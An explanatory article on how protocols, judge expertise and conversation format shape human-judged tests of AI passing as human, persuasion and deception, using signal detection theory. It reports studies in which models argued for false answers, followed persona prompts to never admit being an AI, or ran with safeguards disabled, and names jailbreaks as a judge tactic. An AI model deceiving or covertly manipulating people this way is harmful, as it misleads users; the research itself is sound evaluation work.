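# How Judge Expertise and Conversation Length Shape Human-Judged Tests of AI Deception and Persuasion

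## What people are asked to judge, and how their answers become numbers

Some abilities of AI systems exist only as effects on people. To learn whether a chatbot can pass for a human, talk someone into a false belief or shift a political opinion, researchers put it in conversation with people and record their conclusions. The participants are usually students or paid online workers, and the conversations are usually typed and short. Researchers turn the results into a number that they attribute to the AI system, but the number also depends on the participants and on how the researchers set up the study.

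In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, discuss five reasoning questions with each participant. In one arm, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt, on average, 95% sure of. Some participants, chosen at random, had seen the correct answer after each conversation, and 21% of them ended up adopting the model's last false answer. Of the others, who had seen no correct answers, 48% adopted it.

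Each percentage for how well GPT-4.5 persuades people of falsehoods depends on both the model and the test protocol, so there is no single figure. The protocol includes who judges, what they have to decide, how long they get, what they earn, what they are told beforehand, and how the researchers combine their answers.

AI laboratories publish these scores when they release models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods behind the manipulation results in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in its report under the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. If a change of protocol can double a score, a new model can look safer or more dangerous than the last one even when their abilities are the same.

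### Passing as human

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950. In the original version, as recounted in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden woman and a hidden man who pretends to be her, and has to decide which is the woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. His often-quoted line about five minutes of questioning was a separate prediction about the year 2000. In most modern versions, the interrogator tries to tell a human from an AI. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) points out that Turing didn't specify whether the participants should be laypeople or experts, how much they should know about one another, or what incentives they should have.

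In a two-party test, a person called the judge talks to one hidden partner, the witness, and says whether it is human or AI. The AI's pass rate is the share of its conversations in which the judge calls it human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a test of this kind with five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, real humans 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. ELIZA served as a check witness, a system weak enough that attentive judges should catch it. If they had missed it, GPT-4's 54% would have been evidence of little more than careless judging.

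In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one AI at the same time, then decides which one is human. The AI's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the AI. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%, and the judges' accuracy is 100% minus the win rate. The win rate also depends on how human the human seemed, because the judge chooses between the two. Researchers can also give a finished conversation to a transcript judge, who reads it without having taken part.

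The answers judges can choose from also affect the results. A Finnish study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), let judges say "undecided". Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The study subtracted wrong verdicts from correct ones and divided by the total, which gave a score of 0.03, where zero means chance. If the three undecided judges had been forced to choose, accuracy would have been between 47% and 56%.

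In a harder variant, the system tries to pass as a particular person before judges who know that person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one co-author's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real man over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against a friend imitating him, they picked the system in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a study in which imitations of one volunteer failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers, so whether a system can imitate someone depends on who is judging.

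### Believing something false

Akbulut and colleagues treat persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, and deception is the special case of deliberately causing a false belief. To measure deception, researchers need questions with known answers.

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-option questions, chosen so that people did poorly on them. Participants answered all of them and rated their confidence. Then a persuader spent up to five minutes trying to talk them into an assigned answer, and they answered again. The main score is the share of people who end up choosing the persuader's assigned answer.

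Some of those people would have switched anyway. For their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that a participant would change sides by chance as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence beforehand, from 0 to 1. Someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone who is certain would never switch. In the first experiment, participants felt unsure about the decisive question, and the chance rate averaged 40%. The model's success rate of 79% should be compared with that 40%.

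The choice of question also affects the result. People who never saw correct answers agreed with the consistently wrong model 89% of the time on questions they felt unsure about, and 48% of the time on questions they had answered correctly and felt sure of. The comparison is slightly inexact because the model sometimes argued for the correct answer on the questions people felt unsure about.

### Changing an opinion

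Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers measure how much a conversation shifts them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for one side for two to ten turns, each made up of one message from the participant and the AI's reply, and the participants rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

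Studies use a control group because people's second answers drift even without any argument. If the average rating goes from 50 to 62 among people who talked to the AI and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 12 minus 2, or 10 points. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) has no control group and uses the full change from before to after, because earlier studies with the same design found almost no change in people who chatted about something unrelated. This is safe enough for comparing an AI that argues for a conspiracy theory with one that argues against it, since any drift affects both. But the absolute size of each effect is accurate only if the new participants' ratings would also have barely changed after an unrelated chat.

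The score can change severalfold depending on what the control group does instead of talking to the AI. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, conversations with GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points compared with no persuasion, but the same conversations moved it only 3.6 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

Akbulut and colleagues set a demanding baseline by giving their control group information cards that also favoured one side, so the score measures what the AI adds to one-sided reading. They report it as an odds ratio. If 40% of people who talked to the AI changed sides and 25% of card readers did, the odds are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, so the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards. In the health tasks, a model without explicit instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief that people already held.

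Their main measure of changed minds also depends on whether an answer crosses 50. Moving from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but moving from 5 to 45 does not, even though the change is twenty times as large. Odds ratios based on this measure cannot be converted to effects in points, or the reverse, without the individual answers.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A pass rate depends both on how well judges can tell humans from AIs and on how readily they say "human" regardless of who they are judging. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, measures the two separately.

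Take an invented panel of judges who say "human" to 80% of human witnesses and to 50% of AI witnesses. Call these shares H and F. The panel's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = z(0.80) − z(0.50) ≈ 0.84 − 0 = 0.84.

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) = 0. For other proportions, z(0.80) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.20) ≈ −0.84.

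In the model behind the formula, each witness gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of humanness. Impressions of humans follow one bell curve and impressions of AIs follow another, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The judge says "human" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off. If judges cannot tell humans from AIs at all, the curves coincide and d′ is zero.

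A second panel could form the same impressions but apply a stricter cut-off for answering "human". Suppose it says "human" to 50% of the humans and 20% of the AIs. Its d′ is 0 − (−0.84), again 0.84. The AI's pass rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, although the second panel is no better at the task. The pass rates differ because of response bias, a leaning towards one answer whatever the evidence. The usual measure is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is −0.42 for the first panel and +0.42 for the second. With the shares defined as here, a negative value means a leaning towards "human".

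Something similar happened in *Judging the Judges*. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) gave students and the language model GPT-4o transcripts of finished two-party tests and asked both for verdicts. The students were right 60% of the time and GPT-4o 49%, so they concluded that GPT-4o is less sensitive to the difference between people and machines. Applying the formula to their percentages suggests a different conclusion.

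| Who judged | Humans called human | AIs called human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented panel 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Invented panel 2 | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| Students, Rathi and colleagues | 73% | 47% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o, Rathi and colleagues | 92% | 75% | 0.73 | −1.04 |

GPT-4o separated humans from AIs about as well as the students did. It called 81% of all witnesses human, which made it much less accurate because nearly two thirds of the games had AI witnesses. These values come from rounded percentages pooled over several kinds of AI witness, so the small difference between 0.69 and 0.73 isn't meaningful, but rounding and pooling are unlikely to explain the difference in c.

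The judges in that study called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real humans human 67% of the time. By the same calculation, this gives a d′ of about 0.34. The judges could therefore tell GPT-4 from humans, but only weakly, and far less well than they could tell ELIZA from humans (d′ of 1.21). Without human witnesses in the test, d′ could not have been calculated, and the 54% alone would have looked like guessing.

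In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people agreed with the model on the final question 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% of the time when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 82% therefore doesn't show a talent for deception, because people mostly went along with the model whether its answer was true or false.

Some practical details affect whether two values of d′ are comparable. A share of 0% or 100% would make d′ infinite, so researchers adjust the counts. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds half a case to the count and one to the total, and leaves "not sure" answers out of the calculation. The format matters more, because a judge who compares a human and an AI side by side has two pieces of evidence. Under the standard model, this makes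 z(H) − z(F) larger by a factor of √2, about 1.4, for the same underlying ability. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for the common types of task. A side-by-side comparison also removes any leaning towards "human", because the judge must pick exactly one, but the judge may still lean towards one position, such as the answer shown first.

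### What a protocol contains

The choices fall into six groups: the judges, the format of the task, the time, the pay and instructions, the human competitors, and the pooling rule, which turns many answers into one score or one pass-or-fail result. They are hard to vary one at a time. In their three-party test, Jones and Bergen gave Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B a persona prompt with instructions to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old. It won 45% of games among undergraduates and 65% among paid online workers. Each group supplied both the judges and the human witnesses, so the 20-point difference could come from the judges, the competitors, or both.

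The prompt is part of the system being tested, not the protocol, but reporting it is just as important. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, judges who read transcripts called GPT-4o human 84% of the time when its prompt told it to write informally and make mistakes, and 30% of the time when the prompt told it only to persuade the judge that it was human.

Judges can score differently under instructions that look equivalent. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of written answers, one by a human and one by GPT-5. They told some judges to find the AI's answer and others to find the human's. Choosing one answer also identifies the other, yet z(H) − z(F) was 0.77 for judges looking for the AI's answer and 0.27 for those looking for the human's.

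How long people talk can differ from the limit or minimum a study sets. Jones and colleagues allowed five minutes per conversation, but in their first experiment people used 1.2 minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues paid a fixed fee to anyone who completed two turns, and people stayed for seven. Pay can also depend on the verdict. In the human-only rounds run by Wellyanto and colleagues, the judge and the real person each received $5 if the judge guessed correctly, and the impostor received $10 if the judge guessed wrong.

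The last step is pooling results across groups of judges, and it is the easiest choice to overlook. Jones and Bergen report an overall win rate of 56% for LLaMA with the persona prompt. That figure averages 108 games among students and 139 among paid workers, and neither group's own rate was 56%. A different mix of the same people would have changed it.

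## Questioning one partner, comparing two, or reading a transcript

In a two-party test, the judge has no second witness for comparison and must rely on their own idea of how people write in a chat. In a three-party test, the judge questions an AI and a real person at the same time, so they can ask both the same question and see whose answer looks odder. A judge reading a transcript usually sees only one witness, did not choose the questions, and cannot follow up on a suspicious reply or see how long it took to arrive.

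Signal detection theory predicts how much a comparison should help. A judge comparing two witnesses picks the one who gives the stronger impression of humanness. The human's impression minus the AI's has an average of d′. Its standard deviation is √2 rather than 1, because the variation in both impressions contributes to it. The judge is right whenever this difference is positive, so

accuracy when comparing = Φ(d′/√2),

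where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve to the left of x. A judge who sees one witness at a time and leans neither way is right with probability Φ(d′/2). With the d′ of 0.84 from the invented panels above, that means 66% for single witnesses and 72% for pairs.

Results from GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, provide a check of this prediction. For *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Hager, Rathi and colleagues ran it on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party games. GPTZero was right 77% of the time when it labelled witnesses one by one. Accuracy rose to 89% when Hager and colleagues instead picked the transcript in each pair that GPTZero rated as more probably human. The formula predicts 86%, assuming that the detector didn't favour either label when it labelled single witnesses. The detector and the conversations were the same both times, so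 the gain comes from the format.

Comparing two partners also has drawbacks for human judges. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) calls the three-party format more rigorous, but notes that a judge with five minutes must split them between two witnesses, so the chatbot faces less questioning. Wellyanto and colleagues put the judge, the real person and the impostor in one chat room. This allows the impostor to read the real person's messages and copy their style, which separate windows would prevent.

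Comparing also doesn't help judges whose idea of a human is wrong. If an AI seems more human to them than people do, their d′ is negative, and comparing makes them wrong more often. At a d′ of −0.5, accuracy falls from 40% with single witnesses to 36% with pairs. Judges have made this mistake in practice. In the games that Hager and colleagues reused, the original judges found the human 69% of the time when the AI had no persona prompt and 40% of the time when it had one.

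### One chat against two

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argued that a better-designed test would catch a model that passes a simple one. They recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and compared a two-party test (the single chat) with a three-party test (the double chat), which showed the two partners in separate windows. They ran each version with and without a persona prompt that told the model to make typos, hesitate, use slang and never admit to being an AI.

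| | Single chat | Double chat |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | One, always the AI | One human and one AI |
| Time | 2 minutes | 5 minutes for both together |
| Judge's pay | $0.50 | $0.50, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict |
| Quiz on the instructions | No | Yes |
| Human partner's interest | No human partner | The same bonus if the judge was right |
| Correct without persona prompt | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
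| Correct with persona prompt | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

Accuracy rose by about 25 points without the persona prompt and 27 points with it. Rahimov and colleagues tested both rises with χ², which measures how far the counts depart from what we'd expect if the protocol made no difference. They report values of 4.97 without the prompt and 6.21 with it, but the published counts give 6.21 and 5.24, respectively. The 6.21 seems to have ended up in the wrong row, and the 4.97 matches neither comparison. A common correction for small samples gives 4.82 and 4.20, which don't match the published values either. All of these values exceed 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so both rises remain statistically significant.

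The experiment can't show what caused these results. Rahimov and colleagues credit the double chat with a critical role, but they also changed the time, the bonus and the quiz, and added a human partner who was paid to help the judge. The change in time may matter less than it seems, because five minutes split evenly between two partners is two and a half minutes each, compared with two minutes in the single chat, although a judge can write to one partner while the other is typing. To separate the causes, the researchers would have needed more groups, such as a five-minute single chat with the bonus and the quiz.

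The lack of human partners in the single chat is a more serious problem. Rahimov and colleagues modelled this format on *Human or Not?*, an online game with two-minute conversations, but left out the human-to-human conversations as irrelevant to their aims. A worker who always answered "AI" would therefore have scored 100% in the single chat, and one who tended to assume partners were human would have scored badly, regardless of how well either could recognise an AI. Neither habit would affect a worker's score in the double chat.

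Nobody can calculate d′ for the single chat without knowing how often the workers would have recognised humans, but we can estimate the effect of the format by assuming they had no bias towards answering "human" or "AI" and would have recognised both equally often. Without the persona prompt, the change of format alone should then raise accuracy from 68% to about 75%, well short of the observed 93%. With the persona prompt, it should lower accuracy slightly, from 44% to 41%.

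If the workers would instead have called 80% of real people human, the same formula predicts 82% without the persona prompt and 69% with it. Both predictions are within the margins of error of the double-chat results, which run from 78% to 98% without the prompt (27 correct verdicts out of 29) and from 53% to 84% with it (22 out of 31). So the format might explain almost all of the difference or very little of it, depending on how the workers would have judged real people if they had met any.

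The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny, with about one billion parameters, roughly a four-hundredth as many as the LLaMA model that Jones and Bergen tested. With a persona prompt, it still fooled 23 of 41 workers (56%) in the single chat. GPT-4, a far more capable model, fooled 54% of judges in the five-minute two-party test described earlier. These similar rates do not mean that the two models are equally good at passing as human. A double chat doesn't reliably expose an AI either, since Jones and Bergen's judges did no better than chance against the larger LLaMA model with its persona prompt.

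Rahimov and colleagues conclude that age influences how well people detect AI, but none of their tests by age found a significant difference. Their table of accuracy by age also gives 48% for younger judges and 47% for older judges in one condition, which is impossible because 27 of the 29 judges in that condition were right. Their record of conversation topics is more useful. Many judges made small talk even though they could ask anything. In the double chat with the persona prompt, the weather was the most frequent topic, with 11 of the 31 conversations.

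### Reading someone else's conversation

If live judges mostly make small talk, people who only read the conversation may not be missing much. Two studies by overlapping teams at UC San Diego tested this and got different answers.

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues took 500 transcripts from an earlier two-party test, half with human witnesses and half with AI ones, and had 109 students read 50 each. The live judges had been right about these conversations 64.8% of the time, and the students were right 48.6% of the time. The best GPT-4 witness passed as human with 51% of the live judges and 78% of the students, while the students called only 58% of real people human.

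These rates imply that the readers called about 61% of all the AI witnesses human, which gives a d′ of −0.07. Across all witnesses, they could not tell people from machines, although they correctly identified ELIZA as a machine 85% of the time. The live judges' d′ must have been at least 0.76, the value for 64.8% accuracy with no bias toward either answer.

However, the live judges had come to the test through social media, while the readers were psychology students earning course credit. Rathi and colleagues acknowledged that this difference might explain the deficit.

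Rathi and colleagues removed it in *Judging the Judges*, their 2025 repeat, by drawing live judges and transcript readers from the same student population and running half of the live games, then half of the readings, then the rest of each. The live games involved 111 students and 616 games, and another 50 students read 50 transcripts each. Live judges were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

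| Judges in the 2025 repeat | Humans called human | AIs called human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 71% | 40% | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Transcript | 73% | 47% | 0.69 | −0.27 |

The readers were slightly less sensitive and slightly more inclined to say "human". The overall gap of four points also depends on the mix of witnesses, nearly two thirds of whom were AIs. With equal numbers of humans and AIs, as in the 2024 study, the same rates would give 65.5% and 63%, a gap of 2.5 points.

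The repeat undermines the 2024 study as evidence that reading a transcript is much harder than questioning. But it doesn't prove that taking part makes no difference. Rathi and colleagues report a gap of 0.87 standard errors, so one standard error is between four and five points, and the data are compatible with a true ten-point advantage for live judges.

The readers' score rose from 48.6% to 60% between the studies, although the live judges scored about the same both times and the readers were students in both. One explanation Rathi and colleagues offer is that people from similar backgrounds share ideas about how humans and machines behave, so the 2025 readers were following questions they might have asked themselves. The 2025 readers agreed with the live judge's verdict on 68% of transcripts, compared with 55% in 2024. This explanation remains a guess because the AI witnesses had also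 changed, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to GPT-4o with different prompts.

What the person in the transcript was trying to do also matters. In both San Diego studies, someone was trying to work out whether the witness was human. The conversations in Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, were ordinary chats about subjects such as films and sports, and nobody in them had to identify anyone as human or AI. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, included 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges across six tasks, from captioning images to conversation. In the conversation task, human judges identified 66% of the humans and 53% of the AIs as human, a d′ of 0.34. That is half the value for the readers in the 2025 repeat, although the AI systems and the judges were also different.

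Only some of these chats let judges compare a human with an AI. Judges called speakers human 64% of the time when both were human and 57% of the time when both were AIs, which gives a d′ of only 0.18. When a human was talking to an AI, judges called 68% of the humans and 44% of the AIs human. That raises z(H) − z(F) to 0.62, far more than the factor of √2 would produce. (One sentence in the manuscript says that AIs were easier to spot when talking to each other, but its percentages show the opposite.) Zhang and colleagues think the pattern suggests that people are better at comparing speakers than at judging them one at a time. The AIs may also have written differently when talking to a human.

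Zhang and colleagues then ran a live three-party test on a phone app, and the judges identified GPT-3.5 every time, even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. Live questioning was only part of the reason. Judges could choose their own topics, and the model sometimes refused a question on the grounds that it was an AI. Reply times and lengths were also clues. When Zhang and colleagues switched to LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, judges no longer identified the model every time.

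### AI systems as judges

Transcripts let software replace human judges, which is cheaper and faster. On the same kind of material, AI judges range from worse than guessing to far better than people, depending on the model.

| Transcripts from | d′ of people reading | d′ of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and colleagues, 2024 | −0.07 | GPT-4: −0.70 |
| Rathi and colleagues, 2025 | 0.69 | GPT-4o: 0.73 |
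| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 0.34 | Trained classifier: 0.83; ChatGPT shown one solved example: 0.38 |

GPT-4's negative value means that it distinguished humans from AIs but swapped the labels. It was right 36% of the time, so reversing all its answers would have made it right 64% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found a similar reversal with pairs of written answers, in which GPT-4's answer was typically longer than the human's. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI's or the human's, which made sense only when it was looking for the AI's. GPT-5, tested on newer answers, didn't have this problem. It reached a z(H) − z(F) of about 2 under either instruction, compared with at most 0.77 for people.

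In the 2024 study, Rathi and colleagues also let GPT-4 see its earlier verdicts as it judged 50 transcripts, and its accuracy rose to 58%. That was higher than the human readers' 48.6%, though the sample was small. Rathi and colleagues describe GPT-4 as matching the readers at 58.2%, but that figure is how often readers called real people human.

Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled sentences from the same AI systems it later judged, an advantage that people lacked. When they cut its training to the few examples that people had received with feedback, it did about as well as people. When they tested it on systems left out of its training, it did slightly worse than people, but it saw only single sentences while people saw whole conversations.

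Newer language models need no special training to beat people at spotting the AI. On the pairs in *Inverse Turing Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, while the original live judges had been right 55% of the time. Hager and colleagues caution that both models came out later than the AI witnesses and may have seen text by those witnesses during training. When the witnesses were given persona prompts, Opus 4.6 fell from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5 from 93% to 58%. GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording, kept its accuracy against personas, but it was right only 59% of the time when the AI was ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 caught every time.

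*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a study with a much less favourable result, in which seven chatbots identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. A count of AIs caught, like the single chat, can't separate low sensitivity from response bias.

An AI judge with the same d′ as human judges may still be fooled by different conversations, so matching d′ isn't enough for a laboratory that wants to know whether its system fools people. In the 2025 repeat, GPT-4o matched the student readers in sensitivity, but its verdicts agreed with the live judges' verdicts much less than the students' did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.20 and the student readers 0.43.

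## Which judges can tell an AI from a person

Researchers use "expertise" to mean at least four different things. Each could make experts better judges than students or paid online workers, but in a different way.

Reading or editing a lot of AI output can teach a judge which words and phrases models overuse, and which supposed signs of a machine are out of date. A judge who knows the topic can ask questions that an outsider would get wrong, or notice that a supposed teenager knows too much about tax law. Sharing a background with the human witness, such as a campus, a language or a long friendship, mostly makes the human easier to recognise. Judges who practise on many cases and learn the right answer after each can drop clues that don't work.

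Judges can have one kind of expertise without the others. Someone's oldest friend may never have used a chatbot, and a person who uses chatbots every day may never have learned how often they mistake one for a human.

### Students against online workers

The three-party test by Jones and Bergen compared two groups of lay judges: 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 workers on Prolific, a site for paid research studies, who earned $13.75 for about 50 minutes. Each person played up to eight rounds, half as the judge and half as the human witness. Rounds lasted up to five minutes, and the median game had eight messages. Participants learned whether their verdicts were right only after the session ended. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

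| AI witness | Win rate against students | Win rate against online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) |

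All six systems did worse against the students than against the workers. Overall, the students found the human in 272 of 447 games (61%) and the workers in 272 of 576 (47%). That 14-point gap is large for this kind of test, although *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the version published in *PNAS* in 2026, describes the students as slightly better. The evidence for a gap is stronger for some systems than for others. With a persona prompt, the difference between the groups is about three standard errors for LLaMA but about one for GPT-4.5, so the GPT-4.5 difference could easily be chance.

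Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had an advantage because they shared a background with their human witnesses. A student can ask about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang and expect another student to know. If this explanation is right, the same students might have no advantage with witnesses from other backgrounds. Age could also matter. The AI's persona was 19, while the students averaged 21 and the workers 39. Students probably have a better idea of how a 19-year-old writes. In the workers' tests, the AI was also playing someone about half the age of the typical human witness. Researchers could separate these explanations by having students judge workers and workers judge students.

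The students mistook GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human in more than two thirds of games, even though the actual human was a fellow student.

At the end of the session, participants rated how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither rating predicted accuracy among students or workers. Jones and Bergen report that accuracy was similar even among people who did research with language models or talked to chatbots every day. Students who thought they had done well were in fact more accurate, but workers' estimates of their own accuracy did not predict how well they did. Among workers only, men were more accurate than women, accuracy rose over the session, and people who thought AI was very intelligent were less accurate. With about twenty such tests, about one significant result would be expected by chance.

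### Questions that worked

Judges' questions seem to have affected their accuracy more than their self-reported knowledge did. In 61% of games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had in mind. Judges were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or when they tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful.

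Judges most often cited writing style as the reason for their verdicts, but they were most often right when they cited how directly a witness handled questions or a witness's lack of knowledge about something. Showing too much knowledge can reveal that a witness is an AI, so the persona prompt told the AI not to pretend to have broad knowledge. This also limits how useful a judge's topic knowledge can be, since an expert who quizzes both witnesses on chemistry and decides that the one with better answers is human will often choose the AI.

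These are correlations, and judges chose their own questions. People who try a jailbreak may be better judges in other ways, so the results don't show how much an average judge would improve if taught to use one.

### Readers who are nearly always right

Some people can spot AI-written text with very few mistakes, at least in articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-written, in batches of 60. Journalists wrote half of the articles, and AI models given the same headlines wrote the rest. In the first batch, where the AI articles came from GPT-4o, four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing scored close to chance, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. A fifth reader, who edited AI-written text every day, labeled almost every article correctly.

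Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like that reader. They recruited ten professional writers or editors who often used language models and had edited their output. Five failed a trial of five articles that had fooled most of the original readers. The other five read the full first batch, and four of them reached the required 90%. The study's "experts" therefore had to pass a test as well as have this background, and six of the ten recruits did not qualify. The trial was hard, and some of those who failed it might have done well on ordinary articles.

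The selection also inflates the best-known result. The experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles in the first batch, but that batch was used to select the experts. The other 240 articles are a fairer test. The last row of this table is the average of the published results for each reader.

| Readers | Human articles called human | AI articles called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four non-experts, first 60 articles | 48% | 43% | 0.1 |
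| Five experts, first 60 articles | 97% | 7% | 3.3 |
| Five experts, next 240 articles | 94% | 14.5% | 2.6 |

A d′ of 2.6 is still far above what human judges achieved in the studies described so far. The experts' performance stayed high even though the later batches came from different models and Russell and colleagues had some of the articles reworded or written to avoid the clues the experts had listed. On the batch written to avoid detection, four of the five experts each caught at least 87% of the AI articles, while GPTZero caught 47%.

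The fifth expert shows that skill at detecting one model's writing may not carry over to a later model. This reader caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles in the first batch, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model. They caught none of the o1-pro articles written to avoid detection. The later model used more contractions and casual phrases, and the reader had taken informality as a sign of a human author. A laboratory that certified this reader on GPT-4o and then relied on them to test o1-pro would have concluded that o1-pro's writing was almost undetectable.

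Like the group of five, the 19 people in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) were highly accurate, averaging 87.6% across 16 sets of texts in nine languages. That study was also looking for the upper limit of human ability, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate people in general are.

### Larger studies of ordinary readers

A broader sample of readers did much worse. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected verdicts from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by AI. The readers were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". For unbiased readers, that accuracy would correspond to a d′ of about 0.5. Kalashnikova and colleagues found that readers' personal characteristics, apart from age, affected their accuracy. Two automatic detectors reached 88% accuracy on the same texts.

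Of the 2026 studies, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) makes the most direct claim about expertise, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Participants used a website called JudgeGPT to rate short news items from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Those who said they were more familiar with fake news gave more accurate ratings, with a correlation of 0.35. Loth and colleagues call this an effect of domain expertise.

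However, about 98% of the items were machine-written, so a suspicious person would score well without being able to tell human from machine writing. People who know a lot about fake news may be more suspicious, which would fit the other results. Participants as a whole gave human and machine items almost the same ratings, and they fell into two groups, "Skeptics" who distrusted everything and "Believers" who trusted most of it. To rule out this explanation, Loth and colleagues would have to show that the participants familiar with fake news also rated the human-written items as more human, but only about 46 of the 2,318 judgements (2%) were of human-written items.

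The study's published counts also conflict. It states that 1,054 people each judged at least five items, which would give at least 5,270 judgements, but it reports only 2,318. The correlation of 0.35 is therefore weak evidence that expertise helps, and it concerns knowledge of fake news, not familiarity with AI writing.

### Practice with feedback

Practice has the cleanest evidence of the four because researchers can assign it at random. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages. In each pair, a person had written one passage, and GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same source. Half the participants learned the right answer after each pair, and they averaged 65.1% correct. The others, who learned the answers only at the end, averaged 55.4%. These scores correspond to d′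 values of about 0.55 and 0.2.

People improved only when they got feedback. Their odds of a right answer then grew by about 5% with each pair. At that rate, someone who averages 65% would start at about 55% and finish near 75%, a gain that the average doesn't show.

Feedback seems to have worked by weakening many participants' false belief that the more readable passage was the human one. Participants also said which passage they found easier to read. Without feedback, their odds of a right answer were nearly eight times higher when that passage was the human one. With feedback, the ratio fell to 3.4. People without feedback were also least accurate when they felt most certain, a problem that mostly disappeared in the feedback group.

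How often people used AI made no difference in either group, which agrees with Jones and Bergen's survey. People seem to learn little from exposure without correction. Kalashnikova and colleagues found a learning effect of 0.1–0.2%, which they call negligible. In *AI or Human?* (2025), people talked to a robot controlled by either an AI or a person, and repeated conversations made them more comfortable but no more accurate. Loth and colleagues do report improvement over the first 15 to 20 items, but nearly all the items were machine-written, so a growing tendency to answer "machine" would produce the same result.

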